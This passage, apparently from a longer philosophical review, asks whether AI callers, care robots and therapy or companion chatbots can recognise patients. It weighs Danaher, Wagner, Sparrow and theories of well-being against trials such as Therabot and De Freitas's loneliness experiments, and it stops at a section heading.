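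*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the standard depends on the job. A care assistant may only have to be useful, but in psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, some researchers hold that patients must sense that the carer wants to help them for their own sake. Heart failure is a chronic illness, so the woman who has just left hospital may need more than a care assistant. The attitude these researchers describe is also closer to recognition than to empathy as medicine defines it. A hospital that adopted medicine's looser definition could truthfully call its system empathic without making it any more able to recognise a patient.

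### If it behaves like a nurse

Nobody can directly observe a nurse's regard for her patients. Danaher starts from this kind of limit on what we can know about others in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. Ethical behaviourism, Danaher's theory of what people owe to robots, holds that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that has moral status, people should give it the same status. Danaher accepts that moral status may ultimately depend on consciousness, but argues that the only evidence anyone has of consciousness is behaviour, in a broad sense that includes observable brain activity.

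One test case is the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that looks and acts like a human but experiences nothing. Danaher says we should treat it like anyone else, because nothing could confirm that it was a zombie. Similarly, it would be cruel to stop treating a spouse of twenty years as a person after learning that they were a silicon-based alien from Andromeda.

The argument about what robots are owed extends easily to what they can give. If a nurse's behaviour is enough to justify believing that she takes her patients' reasons seriously, the same behaviour should justify believing it of a machine. As-if recognition that nobody could distinguish from real recognition would then count as recognition for all practical purposes.

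But Danaher requires the behaviour to be consistent. If a friend limps into the office complaining of a sore leg and is jumping up and down the next day, you have good reason to doubt him. Much of the evidence that a nurse takes Albert seriously comes after she hangs up. She argues with the pharmacy, mentions him to the next shift, and is embarrassed if she forgets to ring him back. Linda's demonstration call contains nothing like this, so even by Danaher's standard it is weak evidence of recognition. A system with a long memory and the authority to act for patients could pass more of these tests.

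We would still have to ask what explained the machine's behaviour. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, argues that ethical behaviourism is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation. When a friend limps, we believe that their leg hurts because pain best explains the limp. But if a company has trained a system to sound caring, the training already explains the warm words, so there is less reason to suppose that anyone cares.

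Danaher replies to a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller that evolution designed human beings too, in a sense, and that nobody should deny moral status to a genetically engineered baby. This shows that a designed being can have moral status, but not that warm words are good evidence of an inner life when someone built the system to produce them. Such words may be true, but they carry less weight, as a witness's testimony does when a lawyer has coached her.

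A more radical answer is that recognition is nothing more than behaviour. Kreitmair herself quotes the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who says that to recognise someone is to take or treat them "in practice" as a knowing and acting subject. On a deflationary reading, treating someone this way is all that recognition involves. *Geist in the Machine* reports an experiment in this spirit, in which prompts told AI tutors to treat the learner as an autonomous subject. The tutors' scores rose by 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. But the learners and judges were also language models, so the tutors had no human being to recognise.

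The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose work Wagner discusses, holds that people in practice attribute moral agency, and even responsibility, to something based on how it appears and performs, without first inspecting its inner states. This plausibly describes what people do, but Wagner points out that it can lead them to trust the wrong party. A patient may blame Linda for bad advice and overlook the people who, unlike Linda, could lose a licence or be troubled by the mistake.

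### Recognition at a distance

A letter of condolence can convey recognition although the paper recognises nobody. An AI system might do the same for the people behind it. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of robotic care, which differ in how much those people can do:

- In robot-assisted care, a robot supports a human carer, for example by lifting a patient or cleaning in the background.
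- In teleoperated care, a human carer controls the robot from somewhere else.
- In robot-based care, the robot itself deals with the patient.

A carer can still recognise a patient when working through a remotely operated robot. Laitinen and colleagues describe a pilot study in which nurses examined older people through a telepresence robot with a stethoscope. The patients felt as if the nurse were in the room, although the nurses were frustrated that they could not touch them. A remote nurse also cannot smell the flat or look around it properly, so she has less information about the patient. Robot-assisted care keeps a human carer in the room, but a carer who spends the visit fixing the robot's internet connection may hardly notice the patient.

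An automated phone call is like robot-based care, but with no physical robot. Nobody is listening, so any recognition must come from people who act before or after the call. People can provide some of it beforehand. An architect who puts a ramp beside the steps treats wheelchair users as people with a right to come in, even if she never meets one. Similarly, the designers of an AI caller can make it ask whether this is a good time, stop when the patient says stop, and offer to connect her to a nurse. This is respect in Honneth's sense, which does not require knowing the individual patient.

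A hospital can judge such designs by what Laitinen and colleagues call ought-to-be norms, which apply to a machine even if it has no duties of its own. A care robot ought not to harm people or block their choices and thinking, and it ought to help them meet their needs and act and think for themselves. An AI caller that talks over patients who speak slowly falls short of these norms, even though it is not being rude, and the manufacturer and the hospital ought to fix it or stop using it.

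A health service can also recognise patients by giving them a say. Laitinen and colleagues argue that older people should have a voice in whether their care home brings in robots. They quote the German philosopher Rainer Forst, who thinks that to violate someone's dignity is to ignore them, as though they did not count, when justifying social arrangements. A hospital that consulted former heart patients before automating its calls, and changed its plans in response, would have given weight to their reasons. Although the hospital is no more conscious than the chatbot, the people who run it can listen to patients.

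The people behind a system cannot consider everything in advance. No designer could have weighed the heart patient's wish to stop a tablet that makes her too dizzy to look after her grandson, because they didn't know about it. At most, designers could foresee that patients would have their own reasons and make sure those reasons reached someone able to act on them. If nobody reads what she said, the hospital has ignored her, even though it has respected patients in general.

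### Who answers for a misread call?

In Wagner's account, care depends on what happens to such remarks. Its three elements are responding to patients' needs as they change, attending to each patient as a particular person, and answerability. Answerability means that someone must be able to justify how they understood the patient, take criticism, change course and repair the relationship if they got it wrong, not just pay for mistakes.

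Wagner accepts AI-assisted care, in which clinicians remain answerable for interpreting and communicating. Wagner's main objection is to AI-substitutive care, in which the system takes over part of the work of relating to patients. Wagner also has some concerns about AI-mediated care, in which the system filters or structures what passes between patient and clinician.

Being answerable for a patient's care is different from recognising her as a person. A man in the next bed may listen to a patient and take her worries to heart without being answerable for her treatment. A hospital's lawyers may accept liability while thinking of her only as a claim. Wagner therefore identifies a different defect from Kreitmair's, and a hospital can do more to address the one Wagner identifies.

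Suppose the AI caller asks the heart patient whether she is more breathless than when she left hospital. She says no, she's fine in her chair. She does not mention that she has been sleeping in the chair because she can't breathe lying down, a common sign of worsening heart failure. The system records no change and ends the call, and two nights later an ambulance takes her back to hospital.

A nurse could have made the same mistake, but her colleagues could then have asked why she didn't follow up the remark about the chair, and she could have apologised to the patient and asked about sleep from then on. After the automated call, everyone involved can say that someone else was responsible. The manufacturer can show that the system asked the questions the hospital had approved, and the hospital can show that it followed the manufacturer's instructions. The doctor in whose name the system called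 never saw the answer, because the system had not flagged it.

The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility for high-risk systems among several parties. Omeljančiuk and colleagues explain that the provider must ensure accuracy, documentation and a design that people can oversee. The organisation that uses the system, usually the hospital, must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. In practice, this person may be a clinician, who then has to answer for a system they did not design and often cannot check. Omeljančiuk and colleagues call this mismatch between accountability and control a responsibility gap.

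They accept that hospitals have always shared responsibility among many people. But in an ordinary medical team, each member can in principle explain what they did, and the others can question it. This is not possible if nobody can reconstruct why the system classed "fine in my chair" as reassuring.

Kimani describes two ways this can go wrong. The nearest clinician can become a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish's work on automated systems, and take the blame for failures that began with designers and managers. Or responsibility can spread so widely that a patient's need becomes "nobody's specific moral concern". This can happen without any malfunction. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, tend to read too high in patients with darker skin because manufacturers tested them mainly on people with lighter skin. A patient who sends in readings from home could be in danger even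 though the device is working as its makers intended.

### Would a named clinician be enough?

The hospital could put a nurse's name and number on the discharge letter and make that nurse answerable for the calls. This would help a good deal, because the patient would know whom to ring and any complaint would reach someone obliged to deal with it. Wagner cites focus groups in which patients' trust in AI-mediated care depended on whether a visible clinician remained responsible, whether they could opt out, and whether they could dispute the system's recommendations.

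But a hospital can easily print a name. If the nurse oversees 300 calls in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. If she sees only the calls that the system flags, she will never hear about the chair. She may also work from the system's summaries. Wagner describes a triage service in which a clinician short of time starts from the chatbot's summary and confirms its checklist instead of asking for the patient's own story.

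Even a nurse with the full transcript may accept the system's output too readily. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research finding that clinicians tended to accept an AI system's output uncritically when it matched their first assessment. This led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were. Adding explanations to the system's output did little to reduce the problem.

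Omeljančiuk and colleagues therefore call for "meaningful human control". Hospitals must leave clinicians free to override the system. Its outputs must be traceable and explainable, patients must know its role, and clinicians must keep their authority, including over which tools the hospital uses. They add that a right to override means little if a hospital penalises clinicians for the extra time and tests involved. For the check-in calls, the nurse would need time to listen to some calls the system had not flagged, the power to change its questions, and permission to ring patients back.

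An arrangement like this should satisfy Wagner, because a person would remain answerable for how the hospital understood the patient. Kreitmair would still object to the call itself, since the patient would be talking to no one. How serious this is depends largely on what the hospital does with her words afterwards. If the nurse reads the remark about the grandson that evening and rings the next morning to discuss the tablet, the nurse has recognised the patient a day late, as happens when people write letters to each other. If the nurse checks only that the system's reply was medically safe, someone is still answerable, but nobody has responded to the patient's reason for wanting to stop the tablet.

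## If people are content and well looked after, what could be missing?

If nobody reads a patient's remark about her grandson, she may stay on a tablet that makes her dizzy. That loss is easier to identify than what is missing when everything goes well. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a nursing home where machines do all the work and the residents are happy. He argues that the residents' lives are still going worse than they should.

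### A nursing home without staff

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) describes a long white building between two factories. Instead of windows, it has large screens that show famous parks and gardens, although some residents set theirs to the view a window would give. The beds turn people over and lift them out, wheelchairs steer themselves to the dining hall, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes the residents. Medical staff in an Indian call centre treat residents through one robot, relatives "visit" through another, and nobody from outside has entered the building for five years. The residents chat and laugh with their robot companions.

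Sparrow doubts that people would thrive like this, because they need conversation and touch. To give his opponents the best possible case, he imagines that the residents are happy. He still calls the place a dystopia, even though he allows that they may be happier there than in an ordinary home, where the staff are overstretched, badly paid and sometimes rude.

Some of the horror has little to do with robots bathing people. A society has put its old people in a windowless building and stopped visiting them. The same robots would be much less disturbing if the residents' grandchildren came every Sunday. The residents also have each other, and those who meet daily in the dining hall could become close friends. The story is therefore better evidence against abandoning people than against having machines bathe them. Sparrow turns to theories of well-being to show that the machines are part of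 the problem.

### Three theories of well-being

In philosophy, a person's well-being is how well their life goes *for them*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value. For example, giving money to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Most theories of well-being belong to one of three families.

**Hedonism** holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are, and John Stuart Mill added that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. On any version of hedonism, a resident benefits from a nurse's regard only through its effect on how she feels.

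**Desire theories** hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that the fulfilment of the desire counts, not the feeling of having it fulfilled. A mother who wants her son to be safe at sea has what she wants as long as he is safe, even if she has had no news and is sick with worry. By the same reasoning, a resident who wants her carers to care about her does not get this from a robot that merely convinces her that it does.

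**Objective-list theories** hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life go better even if they bring no pleasure and the person does not want them. Critics call this elitist. But a list can include running one's own life, and someone can believe both that friendship would be good for a recluse and that nobody should force it on him.

### Sparrow's argument for recognition

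Sparrow rejects hedonism because strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy on a morphine drip would be a bad way to care for them. He thinks desire theories do better but count too much as well-being. A man who wants only to collect bottle tops has not lived well just because he dies with a large collection, and a severely depressed woman may want everything she once valued to collapse. People also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. Sparrow therefore adopts an objective list theory of well-being.

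Sparrow argues that two goods belong on any plausible list. The first, which he calls recognition, is having social relations that acknowledge us as particular individuals and as valued members of a community. A courteous official gives us recognition, and an insult is an affront to it. The second, respect, is having our aims count equally with other people's. Having a vote gives us respect, while an assault shows a lack of it. Together, the two goods cover Honneth's three forms of recognition, with love and esteem both falling under what Sparrow calls recognition.

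Sparrow holds that both goods consist in relationships between human beings. Robots have no inner life and do not share human vulnerability, so they can only make people believe they are receiving these goods. He concludes that the residents are worse off without them, even if they never notice.

Sparrow supports his list partly by pointing out that people asked what makes a life go well tend to give similar answers. They probably do agree about love, friends and health, but fewer would think to add being taken seriously by whoever helps them out of the bath. A woman with a devoted family might feel she gets enough of this from them. Sparrow's story also includes doctors and relatives who appear by video link. If a carer can recognise someone through a telepresence robot, as Laitinen and colleagues suggest, the residents may not be as deprived as he says.

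### Can something benefit a person who never notices it?

Suppose two nurses behave in exactly the same way towards a resident, but only one of them cares about her, and she never finds out which. Philosophers who accept the *experience requirement* say the caring nurse does her no more good than the other, because something can benefit or harm a person only if it changes what her experiences are like.

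Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues for this requirement by considering the dead. If things could benefit us without affecting our experiences, they could presumably do so after we died. But van Gogh had an unfortunate life, and his enormous posthumous fame has not made it less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing can benefit the dead, and takes the natural explanation to be that they no longer have experiences.

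Someone who values recognition can answer that fame is a poor comparison, because recognition involves taking part in a relationship and the dead cannot do that. This answer works well for a resident who chats with a nurse every day without knowing how much the nurse cares. It helps less with Sparrow's further claim that recognition benefits people with dementia so severe that they are unaware of being recognised, because they may take little part in the relationship.

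The best-known argument against the experience requirement is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank, unaware that you had plugged in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which would suggest that they want more from life than good experiences. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) applies the point to robots. It argues that most of us want people to love and care for us, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they do.

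But people might refuse to plug in for reasons unrelated to their own good. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, mentions doubts about whether the machine would work and a wish to know what happens to loved ones. It is also unclear how many people would refuse. Stevenson (2018) notes in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists cite experiments with several versions of the machine that found no widespread preference for reality.

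Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, without asking which anyone would choose. Lin thinks the comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive one. In a care home, we could compare two residents who have equally pleasant days, one cared for by staff who take her seriously and the other by robots that convince her they do. Many people will think the first is better off. But because the two lives are equally pleasant, this shows only that recognition is worth something. Sparrow's residents may be happier than people in ordinary homes, so he needs recognition to be worth enough to make up for the difference in happiness.

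Hawkins also discusses a more ordinary example, a person whose supposed friends secretly despise him. His life seems to be going badly even though he is happy. The example is only a limited objection to care robots, because a robot doesn't despise anybody. The man is misrecognised, which may explain most of our reaction. He is also badly mistaken about his friends, unlike a resident who knows that her companion is a machine.

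Hedonists can also try to explain such reactions away. People who value their friends only as a source of pleasure tend to get less pleasure from them. We may therefore be happier if we believe that friendship is good in itself, whether or not it is.

Other philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit people only when they enjoy or want them. A nurse's regard would then not benefit a resident who found it tiresome. Bramble objects that hybrid theories still violate the experience requirement. On these theories, if the nurse stopped caring but behaved the same way, the resident would lose something without feeling any different. The objection matters only to people who accept the requirement, and anyone who thinks the caring nurse does more good has already rejected it.

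### What people gain from machines

While Sparrow asks what robots leave out, *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom, gives more attention to the limits of human empathy. People find empathy tiring and often avoid it, especially with strangers. They feel more for members of their own group, and they will treat others unfairly to help someone they feel sorry for. When Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, it seemed to have none of these failings. They conclude that AI could improve people's lives if it helped more of them feel heard and cared for.

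These were informal trials of one early system, so they are weak evidence of how AI behaves in general. But it is fair to compare AI with real people rather than ideal ones, because a resident's alternative to a robot may be a nurse who has eleven other people to wash before breakfast.

Inzlicht and colleagues also describe risks that should worry even a hedonist, who sees no value in recognition itself. People may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them in particular, and a machine that never tires makes no effort. They may get used to unlimited sympathy and start to find their relatives cold. The relatives may leave the comforting to the machine and become worse at it themselves, as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way. A robot home might begin with happier residents but lose that advantage over several years because family visits had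 become less enjoyable.

In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow published the shorter version of the robot home, which they said was clearly a dystopia. Two philosophers have replied to it. Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, questions whether the home is clearly a dystopia. Danaher argues that robots could in principle be persons, and that a robot that behaved exactly like a good human carer could fill the same role. Since neither is likely soon, Danaher relies instead on the claim that robots can often complement human relationships without undermining them.

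Danaher also discusses Coeckelbergh's list of ten features of good care, which includes a significant amount of human contact. If contact is required for its own sake, robots fail before anyone has explained what is wrong with them. Danaher thinks it is better to look at what contact brings, such as sympathy, practical skill and the involvement of people who love the patient. This seems right, and it means some kinds of contact matter much less than others. For example, an agency worker may show very little sympathy during a rushed wash but a good deal over a cup of tea.

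In *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, Coeckelbergh objects that stories like the one from 2006 portray the old people of the future as if they were today's. People who have lived with computers all their lives are unlikely to see robots as part of a fake world, and may complain if their care home has none. Coeckelbergh agrees that humans must stay involved in care, but is more concerned that people will disengage from other people and things than that they will be deceived. A television can isolate people or give them something to watch together. Similarly, Paro, a robot seal, has encouraged people to talk to each other about it.

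Sparrow doubts that robots would stay in a supporting role. He argues that if a robot meets a real need, a person could have met it too, so the robot can always replace someone. Care providers are under pressure to cut costs, and he thinks it naive to expect them to spend the savings on more human contact. This is a prediction about budgets, and a government could stop it coming true by setting minimum staffing levels. It does not show that a robot is bad for a resident who sees as many people as before.

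### Setting a minimum

Some philosophers ask whether people have enough of each important good, without adding the goods up. *Robots and Human Dignity* (Sharkey, 2014) assesses care robots using an approach of this kind, developed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. She lists ten capabilities that people need for a life worthy of human dignity, such as health, play and freedom of movement. Another is affiliation, which requires both being able to live with others and show concern for them, and having the social conditions for self-respect, including being able to be treated as someone of equal worth.

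Capabilities are opportunities. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Likewise, a resident who turns visitors away has a capability that a resident with no visitors lacks, even if both spend the afternoon alone.

Sharkey finds that most kinds of robot can both expand and restrict people's capabilities. A powered suit that helps a frail man walk might get him to a concert or a friend's house, but a lifting machine that handles him like an object could humiliate him. A monitoring robot can put him in touch with his family by video, but they may then visit less often. A robot seal can calm people and prompt conversations, but playing with it might feel humiliating to someone who has nothing else to do.

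Nussbaum insists that people need an adequate amount of all ten capabilities, so extra comfort cannot make up for too little affiliation. Sharkey doubts this is workable in old age. A robot that stops a man with mild dementia from going out at night restricts his freedom, but it may let him stay out of a care home. Nussbaum has since accepted that some capabilities can take priority when people cannot have them all, particularly those that make others possible.

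Sharkey also points out that Nussbaum's list does not distinguish real care from virtual care, because Nussbaum did not write it with machines in mind. The first part of affiliation mentions concern for "other human beings", which a robot companion cannot satisfy. The second part does not specify who must treat the person as an equal, so it leaves open whether a machine can do so. A supporter of robot care could argue that a polite machine is enough, and Sparrow would reply that a machine cannot treat anyone as an equal.

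### Comparing two homes

Sparrow counts recognition as part of what makes a resident's life go well, so in a broad sense he also judges care by its outcomes. He disagrees with hedonists about which outcomes count, and with people who value more than pleasure about how much each outcome counts.

Robots run home A, and its residents score 8 out of 10 for contentment and 0 for recognition. Home B has kind but hurried staff, and its residents score 6 for contentment and 5 for recognition. (Recognition here includes what Sparrow calls respect. Nobody can measure it this precisely.) Let *w* be the number of points of contentment that one point of recognition is worth. The totals are then:

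- Home A: 8 + (0 × *w*) = 8
- Home B: 6 + (5 × *w*)

Home B comes out ahead when 5*w* is more than 2, that is, when *w* is more than 0.4. The theories disagree about what determines *w* and whether such a number exists.

| Theory | How recognition counts | When home B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Only through how residents feel, which the contentment score already includes | Never, on these scores |
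| Desire theory | As much as the resident wants it | If she would give up more than 0.4 points of contentment for each point of recognition |
| Objective list | As much as it is really worth, whatever she wants | If *w* is more than 0.4 |
| Hybrid theory | Only where she welcomes it | If *w* is more than 1, supposing she welcomes 2 of the 5 points |
| Nussbaum's minimums | As something everyone needs enough of | If home B provides enough recognition and is not below the minimum in anything else |

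For the hedonist, *w* is zero, so home B can be better only if its residents are happier. On a desire theory, the answer can differ from one resident to the next. A woman who values a point of recognition as much as a point of contentment does better in home B, by 11 to 8, while her neighbour who doesn't care about recognition does better in home A, by 8 to 6. If every resident were like one of these two women, home B would produce more total well-being once over 40% of them were like the first, though letting each resident choose would be better still.

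On an objective list, anyone who sets *w* above zero agrees with Sparrow that home A's residents are missing something. But someone who sets it at 0.1 would still choose home A for their own mother, because home B would score only 6.5. To show that home A is worse, Sparrow needs a value above 0.4, and neither his argument nor Lin's comparison gives a reason to choose 0.5 over 0.3. Nussbaum's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't let contentment make up for a lack of recognition, but someone still has to decide how much recognition is enough, and if the minimum were 6, neither home would meet it.

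The result also depends heavily on how home B's staff treat residents. The ranking changes when *w* equals the gap in contentment divided by the gap in recognition. If the staff were so rushed that they scored only 1 for recognition, *w* would have to be more than 2 for home B to rank higher. If they treated residents with contempt, their score would fall below zero and home A would rank higher at any value of *w*. Sparrow accepts that human carers often fail to recognise people, but says that we at least regard this as a moral failing. That is true, but other people's disapproval of her carers does not make the resident any better off.

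Some objections to home A do not fit into these totals. Darwall's middle-aged woman could object to her parents' nagging about broccoli even if the nagging improved her life. Similarly, residents could object if their families had moved them into home A without asking, even if they were better off there according to every theory.

### A lifetime and a telephone call

Sparrow's residents go without recognition from their carers all day, for years, while the heart patient whom an AI system phones after she leaves hospital goes without it for a few minutes. Philosophers distinguish how well off someone is at a particular time from how well her life goes as a whole, and disagree about which matters more. Bramble holds that only how well the whole life goes matters in itself.

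On that view, the call can hardly matter. If the patient is awake for 16 hours a day, a ten-minute call takes up about 0.15% of her waking week. Even if recognition is worth a great deal, she misses very little of it, and correcting the time she takes her tablet easily makes up for the loss. We may therefore be able to infer almost nothing about the call from an argument that home A is a dystopia.

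Minutes are a crude measure, though. Ten minutes in which someone learns that she is dying may affect her life more than a year of pleasant chat, and she may badly need to be taken seriously by the person who tells her.

An encounter can also matter because the person has few other encounters. Sparrow and Sparrow cite Australian figures from 1999 showing that older people who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. They add that cleaners often provide much of the human contact in institutions, and that older people who get help with housework at home value the company at least as much as the cleaning. When a woman tells her cleaner to leave the armchair by the window, another person takes her wishes into account. If a robot vacuum cleaner replaced the cleaner, it could also leave the armchair there, but she might lose her only conversation of the week.

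A person can easily lose most of their human contact without anyone deciding to take it away. A hospital automates its follow-up calls, a pharmacy its deliveries and a council its cleaning. Each change removes only a few minutes of conversation, and none of these organisations knows about the others' changes. Before automating a patient's calls, the hospital could at least ask her who else she will be talking to that week.

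## How good are the outcomes when a machine provides the care?

Sparrow stipulates that the residents of his robot home are happy, and the heart patient's recovery is also invented. Researchers have run experiments on how real people fare with chatbots that offer psychotherapy or company. Both kinds of care consist mostly of talking, so if a lack of recognition makes care less effective, the effect should be easiest to find here.

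### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot trained by researchers at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half Therabot for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

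These percentages compare the users with their own condition at the start. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, so some would have improved anyway. The researchers accounted for this by comparing the users with people on a waiting list, and the users improved significantly more. The researchers also monitored the conversations so they could step in, and they warn that such a system can be dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

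Users rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and therapist together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites similarly high scores for older commercial chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa.

In alliance questionnaires, patients typically rate whether the therapist likes, respects and cares about them. Therabot's high scores are good evidence that its users felt respected, but as-if recognition could produce that feeling, so the scores are weaker evidence against Kreitmair than they first seem. The questions about goals and tasks are easier still for a machine, and even a well-designed workbook might score well on them. The scores for human therapists also came from other patients in other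 studies, so the trial did not directly compare Therabot with a therapist.

### Better than waiting

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list cannot show that being recognised by a therapist is dispensable. Suppose that people on the waiting list improve by 2 points on a symptom scale, that therapeutic exercises add 6 points, and that recognition adds another 3. A chatbot that supplies only the exercises will beat the waiting list by 6 points, whereas a human therapist would beat the waiting list by 9. The trial would give the same result if recognition added nothing, because the chatbot would still beat the waiting list by 6 points.

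A comparison with a waiting list can answer the practical question of whether a chatbot is better than nothing. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says that there is "no replacement for in-person care", but also that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The comparison may still make the chatbot look more effective than it is, since people who know that treatment is coming may put off looking for other help.

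Reviews that pool many trials find smaller benefits than the Therabot figures suggest. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a review of 20 trials of generative AI, 14 of them at high risk of bias. The average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 56% chance of ending up less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. A stricter calculation could not rule out zero effect on depression, and the effect on anxiety was not statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a larger effect on depression, 0.40, but practically none on anxiety.

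The benefit also seems to depend on what the machine is compared with. In trials with students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* finds a benefit of 0.41 for depression when the comparison group got little or nothing. When the review pools two comparisons with another conversational program, it finds no reliable advantage, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

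### Comparisons with human therapists

A few trials compare machines with people. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, includes Spytska's randomised trial with 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in war zones. One group used a chatbot every day and the other saw a therapist three times a week. On one standard scale, anxiety fell by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with the therapists. Kreitmair would expect this difference, but three hours a week with a trained professional provide much besides recognition, including more skilled treatment.

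In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with human peer counsellors over four weeks, and told participants that the counsellors were AI as well. This separates the effect of what a human does from the effect of what people expect of a human. But with 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

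*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports the most informative trial of 2026. The Swedish trial enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people test their fears and face what they avoid. Four of the six groups received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. A language model drafted the feedback for two of these groups, and human therapists, most of them psychology students near the end of their training, wrote it for the other two. The researchers told one group in each pair the truth about the source and misled the other. All participants had agreed in advance that they might be misled. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list.

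People who took the course improved much more than those who waited. After nine weeks, those who received AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale than those who received human feedback, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither the real source of the feedback nor what people were told about it made a detectable difference to their symptoms or to the therapeutic alliance.

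But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI feedback no worse than human feedback only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, and their results were compatible with a disadvantage of up to 5.91 points. They had planned to enrol 480 people, and almost half of those who received feedback gave no final score.

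The comparison is even harder to interpret because people who took the course alone did about as well as people who got feedback, although fewer than half of them reported a final score. If feedback of any kind did little good, the trial could hardly have shown that human feedback was better.

This trial also did not test a machine on its own, because a psychologist read every AI message before it went out. The psychologist never changed one, so the patients got the machine's words, but somebody was answerable for them in Wagner's sense.

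Afterwards the researchers offered to reveal who had really written the feedback, and only about a fifth of participants accepted. Most people would want to know who had written them a love letter, but recognition may not matter much in weekly comments on homework. If so, we can learn little from the trial about a frightened patient who wants someone to understand why she can't stay in hospital.

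If a much larger trial found that chatbots and therapists reduce symptoms equally, that would be strong evidence that chatbots can treat the condition. It would not show that recognition contributes nothing, because a chatbot's other advantages, such as being available at three in the morning, might make up for the lack of recognition. It also would not count against Sparrow's view that recognition is good for patients in itself, since no symptom scale measures that.

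### Fifteen minutes less lonely

Loneliness should be harder for a machine to relieve than social anxiety, since lonely people lack human company. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) ran several experiments to test whether AI companions can relieve it. In one, they assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

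| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

All three kinds of chat reduced loneliness significantly, and YouTube did not. The AI companion did about as well as the human, even though it ran on a version of GPT-3, which was old by 2024. But the human was a stranger the participants had met through an online job site, so the experiment does not compare the companion with a friend, or with a nurse who has known the patient for years. The groups were also small, with 32 to 58 people in each.

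In a second experiment, people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered daily questions about their loneliness. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during each day's chat. The drop was about the same size from the second day on, so the relief did not build up. The control group also became less lonely over the week, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have come across as caring.

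De Freitas and colleagues then looked for what produced the relief. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4 with different instructions. The warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant reduced it by 2.1. A program that would only help with sums, units and grammar did not reduce it. People who used the companion also reported feeling heard, meaning understood, validated and cared for. They rated it 71 out of 100 on questions such as whether it had put itself in their shoes, compared with 25 for the assistant. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the difference in relief than how competent people thought the chatbot was.

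This supports the outcome-focused view, because people felt heard by something they knew to be a machine and were less lonely afterwards. It is less certain that they were less lonely because they felt heard. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not control who felt heard, and they asked about feeling heard and loneliness after the same conversation. People whom the chat had cheered up for some other reason may have rated it as more understanding.

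### After two weeks or more

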